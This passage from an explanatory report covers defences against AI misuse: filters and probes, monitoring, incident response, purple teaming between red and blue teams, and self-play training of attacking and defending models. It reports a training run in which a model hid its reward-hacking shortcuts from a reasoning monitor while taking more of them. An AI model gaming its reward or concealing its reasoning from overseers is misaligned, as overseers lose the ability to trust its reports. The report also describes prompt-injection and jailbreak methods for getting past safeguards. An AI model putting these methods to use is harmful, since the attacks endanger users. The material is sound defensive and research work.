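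Each of the probe's training examples had one label for the whole exchange, so the innocent opening of a harmful answer was labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave little weight to passages that the probe rated harmless, so that it didn't learn to flag ordinary openings. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens (word fragments), so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

Hired attackers tested four designs. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

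| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything. This is a good way to measure over-refusal before release because the classifiers' mistakes don't affect users.

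The cost saving is the clearest result. If the older classifiers still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new ones would add less than 1%. The improvement in over-refusal is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and two other designs in the table had lower rates than the final one.

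The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Because only one serious weakness was found, the final design's true rate of such weaknesses could be higher than the older design's. The hours of attack are also inconclusive, because they depend on who was attacking. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

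A filter can still be useful when attackers get past it. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, because the model had to handle the disguise as well as the question. This benefit may not last, since Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the drop in score disappears as models become more capable.

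### Monitoring across conversations

Monitoring can connect events that look harmless on their own, such as one suspicious link appearing in hundreds of email summaries. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. It starts with probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, and people handle the response.

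Monitors raise many false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only about 2% of the roughly 5,095 alerts would be for real attacks. At five minutes per alert, staff would spend about 425 hours finding those 95 attacks.

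Raising the catch rate to 100% would hardly change this. The blue team would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be correct. It could also run a second detector, with the same error rates, on only the flagged conversations. If the second detector's mistakes were independent of the first's, about 90 attacks and 25 false alarms would remain flagged, but all 5,000 false alarms would remain if it made the same mistakes.

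An alert that is right 2% of the time can justify a closer look but not a ban. Repeated alerts are stronger evidence. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three or more in ten harmless conversations would be about 1 in 70,000. But they aren't independent for a toxicologist, whose ordinary work may trigger the detector every day. Before closing an account, someone should check what the user was trying to do.

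Monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat, since it involves keeping and sometimes reading their conversations. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has red teams attack the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but developers may already have tuned the monitor to catch them. Simulated attacks can be new, but AISI warned in November 2026 that a monitor's results can be misleading depending on the choice of attack policy, which is roughly the simulated attacker's strategy. For example, a monitor that catches a clumsy attacker may miss one who waits until an attack is less likely to be noticed.

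### Incident response

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides incident handling into detection and triage, investigation and response, and external reporting. For the email assistant, triage would mean deciding whether a strange link came from an attack or a newsletter. The company might respond by removing links from all summaries while engineers look for the cause, and it would then tell the affected users.

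Some responses can be automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI trains its models without internet access and stops a run if monitoring detects that the model has got online. For research workloads, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Staff may take up to 30 minutes to check whether a severe alert is false, so deciding to halt the output could take much longer than halting it.

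Incident response is the only layer designed for when the others fail, and it limits the damage from attacks that have already succeeded. It requires people on call at all hours, and it can interrupt service for everyone because of one attacker. The blue team tests it through rehearsals. A useful one starts at an inconvenient time, includes at least one false alarm, and continues until someone has restored the service. Stopping after the shutdown would leave the restart untested, which is where OpenAI went wrong in July.

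### When layers fail together

Suppose three layers of defence each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three fail on the same attacks, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing. Each layer's test result is the same in both cases, even though a hundred times as many attacks get through in the second. Adding a fourth layer of the same strength would reduce the share to 0.01% if failures are independent, but leave it at 10% if all the layers fail on the same attacks.

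Real systems usually fall somewhere in between. If 5% of attacks use a language that none of the layers understands, at least 5% will get through, however many such layers the developer adds. Layers tend to fail together when developers build them from the same model, train them on the same examples, or run them through the same faulty software.

To measure how many of one layer's misses the next layer catches, the blue team can run every attack against each layer separately, with the others switched off, and record which ones get through. In Sharma and colleagues' replay of bounty attacks, the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other two layers.

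Cunningham and colleagues compared layers using about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. The probe and a separate classifier agreed less often about which exchanges were suspicious than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe was trained on much the same examples. The researchers chose the best mix using the same attacks on which they reported its performance, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mix did almost as well. A blue team choosing its next safeguard should therefore prefer one that uses a different kind of signal, even if a second copy of its best filter scores higher alone.

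Layers that fail independently on an average attack don't guarantee protection from a determined attacker, who will look for the rare attack that beats every layer. Giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request helps stop the attacker from defeating the layers one at a time.

### FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI proposed its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, alongside its rankings of what different models cost to break. Version 1.0 requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a defined set of common jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No known or easily found attack of these kinds should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so blocking a published list would not be enough.

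The standard specifies a result and leaves the design to the developer. Timm and colleagues recommend independent input and output filters, probes, and training the model on whose instructions take priority. They also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which may show that it is complying with a harmful request even when the final answer is in code. Developers should test combinations of attacks as well as single techniques. FAR.AI argues that this is a fair minimum because competitors already use such defences in their products.

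A buyer learns more when a model fails the standard than when it passes. A failure means that a known kind of attack that takes few resources works against the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that a pass does not certify a model as secure. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, and its tests cover only conversations, so they wouldn't show whether an email assistant is safe from prompt injection. The tests also don't check whether the harmful answers are accurate.

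The standard also tests models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Anthropic's 2025 prototype shows how tempting it can be to gain robustness by refusing too much. If a government adopts the standard for its own purchases, as FAR.AI suggests, it should add a limit on over-refusal.

### What a blue team should show before release

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, points out that developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards against biological misuse work. AISI has proposed a five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards, meant to suit many threat models. Whatever process it follows, a blue team should be able to report five things. The figures below are invented and continue the email assistant example.

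| Measure | How the team obtained it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 300 attacks that the defenders had never seen, 50 from each of six families | 285 caught (95%); in the worst family, 38 of 50 (76%) |
| False alarms | A shadow deployment on 200,000 ordinary emails from volunteers | 60 wrongly flagged (0.03%) |
| Time to detect | Ten attacks planted at random hours | Eight noticed, typically after 12 minutes and at worst after five hours; two missed |
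| Time to fix | Every serious finding from the red team's test | Typically two days; at worst nine |
| Rehearsed response | An unannounced exercise on a Sunday night | Summaries switched off in four minutes; nobody could reach the person authorised to tell customers |

The 76% detection rate for the weakest family is more useful for the release decision than the high overall rate, because an attacker who discovers that family will use it every time. The team should also state the false-alarm rate as a daily workload and say who will handle it. At two million emails a day, 0.03% means 600 wrongly flagged messages to review.

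The average time to detect attacks can mislead if it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. A team that caught only the two most obvious of ten attacks, each within a minute, could appear faster than a team that caught all ten. Time to fix should run until the repaired system passes a retest, since engineers can release a patch that doesn't work. The team should separately report how long it takes to apply a temporary measure, such as switching off a feature.

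These times determine how many people an attack harms. If an attacker sends 500 emails an hour and 2% succeed, there will be ten victims an hour. Including the four minutes needed to switch off summaries, the typical detection time of 12 minutes would lead to about three victims, and the five-hour delay to about 50. For the two attacks that nobody noticed, the number would keep rising until a user complained.

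## Purple teaming: attackers and defenders working together

A blue team can't learn from an attack it never noticed, but the red team usually has a record of it. Sharing that record speeds up repairs, but once the defenders know about an attack, nobody can test whether they would have noticed it on their own. It therefore usually makes sense for the teams to work separately first.

### How European banks do it

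Banking has the most precisely specified form of purple teaming. Under a European Union law on digital resilience, significant banks must undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) sets out the method in the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). Red teams attack the live systems the bank depends on.

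Purple teaming used to be optional in most of these tests. An earlier guide, DNB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices*, published by the Dutch central bank, only "highly recommended" it after the attack. It became a fixed part of every test in January 2025 with the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025). Together with the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), this gives the following order:

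1. The red team attacks for at least twelve weeks. The control team knows about the test, but the blue team doesn't.
2. The blue team learns of the test and receives at least a draft of the red team's report.
3. The blue team writes its own report, matching what it saw and did to the red team's actions.
4. The two sides replay the attack together, on the live systems where possible.
5. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack phase, they hold a purple teaming exercise on subjects that they choose jointly.

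In the final exercise, the teams can return to any step of the attack that gave the defenders trouble. The red team repeats the step slowly, and the blue team reports every alert, log entry or blocked action it sees at each point. The ECB lists five situations that warrant this. In a red team's report they all look like successful attacks, but they need different fixes.

| What happened in the test | What probably needs repair |
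|---|---|
| The attack left no trace in the blue team's logs | What the system records |
| The logs held a trace, but nobody recognised it as an attack | The rules that turn records into alerts |
| An alert went off, and staff mishandled it | Staffing, training or the number of false alarms |
| Staff responded, but the response didn't work | The response procedure |
| The response closed that route, but the attackers reached their goal anyway | The other routes, or the speed of the response |

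The teams can also explore attacks that never took place. They might try a variation of an attack on a different kind of computer, or discuss with senior managers how the bank would restore lost services. Since the defenders are watching, the red team can try steps that were too risky during the blind phase.

The ECB allows cooperation during the attack phase only as a last resort. The head of the control team must first suspend the test. The test manager, an official who can invalidate the exercise, must then agree that it can't continue in any other way. The test might reach that point because a real attack has arrived at the same time, or because the blue team is about to shut down an essential service or has called the police. Detection alone doesn't justify cooperation, since the control team can sometimes explain away what the defenders saw with a cover story, such as a routine penetration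 test, or pause the test until their suspicion fades. The ECB warns that teams often waste such a pause by resuming with the method the defenders had detected.

One way to continue is "catch and release", which suits the last stage of a test, when the blue team keeps finding the attackers and blocking their accounts. The blue team learns that a test is under way on certain machines, but not necessarily what the attackers' goals are. When it detects something on those machines, it reports this over a dedicated channel, and the red team says whether it was responsible. If the activity is part of the test, the blue team unblocks the account and the attack continues. The bank can then record the detection and still learn what would have happened if the defenders had missed it. In a war game, the blue team also knows the attackers' goals.

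The ECB's advice rests on experience from earlier tests, and not all of it suits AI products. Surprise matters when people are part of the defence, because staff who expect an attack watch their screens more closely, but a filter gives a message the same score whether or not its developers expect an attack. An AI company could therefore run a short unannounced test of its incident responders and test its filters openly. Even so, the filters' developers shouldn't see the attacks until the first measurement is over, because they could tune the filters to those particular attacks.

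### Joint work on AI systems

In the simplest arrangement, the red team reports the flaws it finds and the blue team fixes them alone. This works well when the cause is clear. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

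If CAISI had reported the two flaws as soon as it found them, OpenAI might reasonably have given them low priority. But an engineer who knew the whole product might have seen sooner that the flaws were dangerous in combination. Testers therefore have good reason to discuss unfinished findings and to label them as unfinished.

The teams can also replay attacks against the logs, as banks do. With a language model, they should start from the log of the original attack, because rerunning it may produce a different result. They put the filter's scores, the model's written reasoning, its tool use and any alerts on one timeline, then rerun the attack several times to see where the runs diverge. They may find that a failure the red team filed as a jailbreak involved a message that never reached the filter.

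In an open joint session, the attackers try ideas while the defenders watch and explain how the safeguards work. The attackers find working attacks faster when they can see a filter's score after every attempt, but these successes shouldn't count toward an attack success rate, since ordinary attackers wouldn't have this help.

Finally, the teams can work in rounds of attack, repair and retest. A summary on daily.dev of a post by Google's security team describes how Google does this for prompt injection in its office software. The team collects new attacks from human testers, automated attackers, a bounty programme and public sources. Software expands each attack into many artificial examples, engineers retrain the filters on them, and simulations of complete attacks measure the result. Some developers automate the whole cycle by training an attacking model and a defending model against each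 other.

### AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI worked in such rounds with two developers in 2025. Its own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is brief and refers readers to the companies' posts for details, so most of the evidence comes from the companies whose products AISI was testing.

In May 2025, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test others separately. The teams met about once a week. After each set of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and sometimes built a special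 configuration for the next test. AISI then attacked again.

AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI trained its classifiers further, corrected how it enforced its policies, and changed the product's engineering. Because AISI tested the whole product, it also found settings that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed this problem, which further classifier training could not have fixed.

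AISI judged that the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, and it concludes that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. That is reasonable for an attacker using one account, but less certain for one who spreads the attempts over many, because the test counted warnings and did not measure how quickly OpenAI would have connected the accounts.

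Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of its constitutional classifiers, some before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers also received design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong protection. The teams were in contact daily at critical times.

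The government testers found prompt injections, disguised requests and other attacks that got past the classifiers. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the usual detection missed them. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. This is the most useful part of either company's account because it shows that testing led to a design change. The testers also built software that repeatedly revised a weaker jailbreak until it became universal. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its defences when it published its post in September.

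In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reports that the biological work with the two companies found "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The search was clearly productive, but it is harder to tell how much cooperation contributed, because AISI also had unusual skill, deep access and several months, and neither company compares the results with what the same people would have achieved working separately.

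A fair comparison would need several pairs of equally skilled red and blue teams, all with the same system, access and budget. Half the pairs would talk throughout, and the others would exchange only a final report. A new set of attackers would then test all the repaired systems without knowing which pairs had cooperated. This would be expensive, but a company could run a small version on different parts of one product.

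The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's red team was still sharing the problems it found. Joint work on one subject doesn't ensure that safeguards on other subjects will hold, as AISI showed when it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards.

### Purple Llama

Meta has used the name "purple" for a set of tools rather than an exercise. *Announcing Purple Llama* (7 December 2023) introduced an "umbrella project" for developers who build on open AI models. The project's first release contained CyberSec Eval, a group of cybersecurity benchmarks, and Llama Guard, a classifier that filters a model's inputs and outputs. The project description, *Purple Llama*, explains that Meta chose the colour because reducing the risks of generative AI requires both attack and defence.

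The benchmarks covered part of the attackers' work and the classifier covered part of the defenders', but a developer could use both without attackers and defenders ever talking to each other. The first release also had an important gap in its coverage of prompt injection. Willison complained in *Announcing Purple Llama*, a blog post with the same title as Meta's, that the material mentioned it only once and described it incorrectly.

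Meta later filled much of that gap. In April 2025 it released LlamaFirewall, a framework that combines a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, a check on an agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking, and a scanner for insecure code (The Hacker News, 2025). At about the same time, Meta released Llama Guard 4, which can check images as well as text. By then it was offering all of these as "Llama Protection" tools.

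In June 2026 Meta still used the older name, Purple Llama, for an active repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had archived its repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama. In August its website still carried instructions for the project's injection detector, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, beside its newer Muse models. The project's tools therefore outlasted its slogan. But when a company says it uses Purple Llama, its customers learn which software it installed, not whether its attackers and defenders work together.

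### A worked example: the clinic's booking agent

Suppose a clinic wants to release an AI agent that reads and answers patients' emails and can book, move and cancel appointments. The clinic and all figures in this example are invented. The attacker in the threat model is an outsider who can send emails from an ordinary address. An attack succeeds if the agent changes or reveals another person's appointment. The test runs on a sealed copy of the system with fictional patients. The copy's alerts go to the clinic's technical staff in the usual way, with no sign that they come from a test.

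In the blind round, the red team makes 1,000 attempts, of which 60 succeed. The staff notice 15 of these and do not know that they missed the other 45. The clinic therefore starts with an attack success rate of 6% and a detection rate of 25% for successful attacks.

The two teams then replay the 60 successful attacks. They test each suspected cause by repairing only that cause in another copy and running the attacks again. They trace all 60 to three causes.

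| Cause | Successes | Noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent follows instructions in an email as if the clinic had written them | 28 | 11 | Train the agent to treat emails as requests from outsiders |
| The booking software lets the agent change any appointment, whoever sent the email | 20 | 4 | Check the sender against the patient's record before any change |
| The filter doesn't read attachments | 12 | 0 | Make the filter read them |

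The replay also explains the 45 misses. In 26 cases the logs recorded nothing useful. In 12 they recorded the attack but no alert went off, and in 7 an alert went off but nobody opened it. More sensitive alerts would have helped with the 12 but not the 26, and might have led to more unopened alerts by adding to the queue.

After the repairs, the clinic reruns all 1,000 attacks, including the 940 that failed the first time, because a repair can create a new vulnerability. It runs each of the 60 successful ones 20 times, because the agent's behaviour varies. Every attack fails. But 20 runs are too few for the least reliable attacks. One that worked 5% of the time before the repairs would have about a 36% chance of failing all 20 runs even if the repairs had no effect on it.

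A new red team then runs 1,000 held-out attacks, and 18 succeed. Eleven arrive through calendar invitations, which the booking software accepts without checking the sender. The other seven get the agent to reveal an appointment, which the new check doesn't prevent because it covers only changes. The defenders had repaired the three causes they knew about, and the first red team had never tried calendar invitations.

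The success rates of 6% before the repairs and 1.8% after them come from different attackers, so the drop may not be due to the repairs. The clinic can check by running the held-out attacks on the unrepaired system as well. If about 60 succeed there, the repairs removed about 70% of the successes. If only about 20 succeed, the fresh team's attacks were weaker and the repairs hardly helped against them.

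Lastly, the clinic sends the system 2,000 ordinary emails. Before the repairs the agent wrongly refused 20 of them, or 1%, and now it wrongly refuses 50, or 2.5%. If 400 patients write each day, the number turned away rises from four to ten. Most of those turned away are parents and carers writing from an address that isn't in the patient's record. The clinic could send these requests to a receptionist, but attackers could then target the receptionist, and the clinic would have to repeat all three retests because the system had changed.

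None of the retests can replace the others. A filter that had only memorised the 60 successful attacks would pass the first and third retests and fail only on the held-out attacks. An agent that refused every email would do perfectly against both sets of attacks, but no patient could use it. The clinic still needs to rerun the old attacks, because the fresh team may not try them and a later update could bring back a fault that everyone believes is fixed.

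### When cooperation backfires

The clinic's perfect score on the old attacks shows the most common danger, which is that defenders fix only what the red team reported. They know exactly what those attacks were, and the quickest way to close a report is to stop that attack. Expanding each attack into many variations, as Google does, helps with different wordings, but variations on an email would not have led the clinic to calendar invitations. The red team can hold back some of its own attacks as an easy check. Attacks from a separate team are a better check, since people tend to repeat their own habits. In either case, a held-out attack works as a test only until the defenders study it. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that even a model trained to resist attacks isn't "completely immune", so testers need new attacks for as long as the product is in use.

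Cooperation also makes later tests less surprising. After the replay, the clinic's staff know what an attack on the booking agent looks like and may suspect that another test is coming. If they notice more attacks in the next round, they may have improved or may just be more alert that week. The clinic would learn more by testing again some months later, at an hour when different people are on duty. The ECB also found that defenders can struggle to switch from fighting the red team to helping it. It advises the attackers to go first by explaining their methods and acknowledging what the defenders did well.

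Teams that work together for a long time may also develop the same blind spots. Anthropic found that access to its documents helped testers concentrate on the most valuable areas instead of "searching blindly", and that long partnerships uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. But a list of known weaknesses covers what the developer already worries about, and a team that follows it closely may never find the equivalent of the calendar invitations. A developer can keep its long-standing partners for the difficult attacks and also pay a few newcomers who haven't seen the documents.

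The most troubling failure is a fix that only hides the problem. For example, the blue team might learn from a model's written reasoning that the model is taking forbidden shortcuts. Training the model to stop writing about the shortcuts would make the alerts disappear, but the model might keep taking the shortcuts.

Google observed this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with "reward hacking", meaning getting a high score without properly doing the task, became 61% less frequent during training, while solutions with the marks of reward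 hacking became 26% more common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made the model take more of them, because models can also get better at finding shortcuts during training.

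Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for training more than once against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out. Redwood adds that this did limited damage to Anthropic's safety case, because the company's risk report didn't rely much on reading that reasoning. The damage would be greater for a developer that depends on such monitoring.

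A purple team is especially likely to make this mistake on purpose, because its job is to turn detections into repairs. Before any retraining, the two sides should agree which detectors the trainers may use and withhold at least one. They should also check the behaviour itself. The clinic, for example, could compare its booking records with what patients asked for and ignore the agent's explanations.

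## Training attacking and defending models against each other

Developers can automate much of the cycle of attack, repair and retest by training an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Researchers call this self-play, a term from programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. Both models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward based on the result of each attempt and gradually does more of whatever earned high rewards.

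The rewards have to be designed so that neither model can earn them through shortcuts. An email assistant rewarded whenever an attack failed could earn the reward by ignoring all email, so the defender should be rewarded only if it resists the attack and still completes the user's task. The attacker should be rewarded only for failures that the attacker in the threat model could have caused. A failure caused by rewriting the user's own request, for example, would not count.

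A model trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to stop those attacks and little else. In self-play, an attack stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

### What the theory promises

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove a theorem about where this contest could end. They call their method Self-RedTeam and first released it in 2025. In the theorem's version of the game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a judge gives the exchange a score *r*. An unsafe response scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. The attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible, and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

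min over attackers, max over defenders: average of *r*(prompt, response)

In this zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every possible prompt.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could send only that prompt and hold the average score at −1, the lowest possible. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the average must be −1. But the defender could raise it to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two are not at equilibrium.

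This argument assumes that a plain refusal scores 0 and not less, because otherwise the defender might have nothing safe to fall back on. It also assumes an accurate judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the defender can keep giving that answer at equilibrium.

If a defender's responses vary, as an LLM's usually do, the theorem guarantees safety only on average, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. For a prompt that the attacker never uses, the defender could give a harmful answer 40% of the time and a perfect one 60% of the time, since the average score would still be 0.2. Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker would never send. At that equilibrium, a defender that can always refuse never gives an unsafe response.

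A Nash equilibrium can also be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, and no answer to them scores higher than a refusal. If the defender refuses everything, even requests for homework hints, the two models are at equilibrium because neither can improve its result by changing strategy. Liu and colleagues avoid this by also giving the attacker harmless requests. The attacker makes them look suspicious and earns a reward if the defender refuses them.

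Training in practice may not reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee it. Wen and colleagues call computing an exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for LLMs. Each side improves in small steps, using only the prompts that the attacker happened to send, while the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. The two sides can cycle through the same strategies, like rock-paper-scissors players who each keep switching to beat the other's last move. One side can also get so far ahead that the other stops learning. For example, an attacker that never succeeds can't tell what to improve. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the attacker alone first so that the defender doesn't dominate.

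The rewards used in training also differ from those in the theorem. Liu and colleagues add rewards for using the right format and for preserving the intent of the original request. They treat these as rules that restrict both players, and argue that the theorem still holds for the restricted game. But the theorem then covers only attackers that follow the rules. The proof also needs a small repair, because it uses a defender that refuses everything, which would break the rule against refusing harmless requests. A defender that refuses only harmful requests could replace it, if it can identify them.

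### Self-RedTeam and MAGIC

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a plain request. As the defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

Liu and colleagues tried this on five small open-weight models, which are now old. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests in one test from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training against fixed attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. On a collection of well-known public jailbreaks, the two kinds of training did about equally well, with attack success rates of 10.6% and 10.4%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, matches the result of a much easier test, in which the success rate of undisguised harmful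 requests to a Llama model fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Self-play had a clearer effect on the variety of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30%.

MAGIC uses separate models for attack and defense, because Wen and colleagues think that opposite goals would pull a single model in conflicting directions during training. They train one model while freezing the other, then swap. Before that, they train the attacker on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, since an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first four rows are attack success rates, so lower is better.

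| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Automated attacker, older method | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Automated attacker, newer method | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Attacks over several messages | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

The fall from 36.5% to 2.3% comes from a test whose judge was the same model that had supplied the rewards during MAGIC's training, so MAGIC may have learned partly to suit that judge. In the tests with the two automated attackers, a different model was the judge, and MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was much smaller. The choice of judge probably also explains why the original model scored 36.5% here but 30.3% on the same test in Liu and colleagues' paper.

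The 85.4% success rate is harder to reconcile with an equilibrium. It counts a harmful request as a success if any of ten attack strategies works, which is a demanding standard for the defender, but a patient attacker would try all ten. Wen and colleagues interpret the attacker's slowing progress as a sign that the contest was reaching an equilibrium, but progress can also slow because the attacker has stopped finding new kinds of attack.

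Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that never changed. In one test, disguised requests succeeded against this defender 12.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC, but it answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in the table's last row. In that comparison, training against an adapting attacker reduced over-refusal but did not reduce successful attacks.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

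OpenAI applied self-play on a far larger scale to build GPT-Red, an attacking model that specialises in prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, say that its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented training run devoted to safety. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as answering a question from a user's inbox, and one of several defending models to carry it out.
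2. It picks a place where an outsider's text could enter, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as getting private data sent out. The attacker typically also sees the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it reacts, revises them and submits one final attack. Only the final attack counts.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. It may have to fit the format of a real email, for example, or stay below a certain length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
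5. The program inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program scores the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it completed the user's task.
7. Training adjusts both models in the light of their scores.

If the defender ignores the attack but fails to finish the task, neither side succeeds. This game is therefore not strictly zero-sum, and Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

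The validity check in the fourth step matters because reinforcement learning rewards any trick that works. Without the check, an attacker could learn to alter parts of the task that no outsider could reach, and so score well without finding anything the defenders needed to fix.

In the third step, the attacker can revise its drafts, which usually works better than making separate attempts. In OpenAI's comparison, this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

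The training program uses several defenders because, in early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker has to probe each one. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders, then took attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt its methods to its opponent. Varied attacks also improve a product's defences, since a product trained on a single style of attack would learn to resist only that style.

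### Training and testing GPT-5.6

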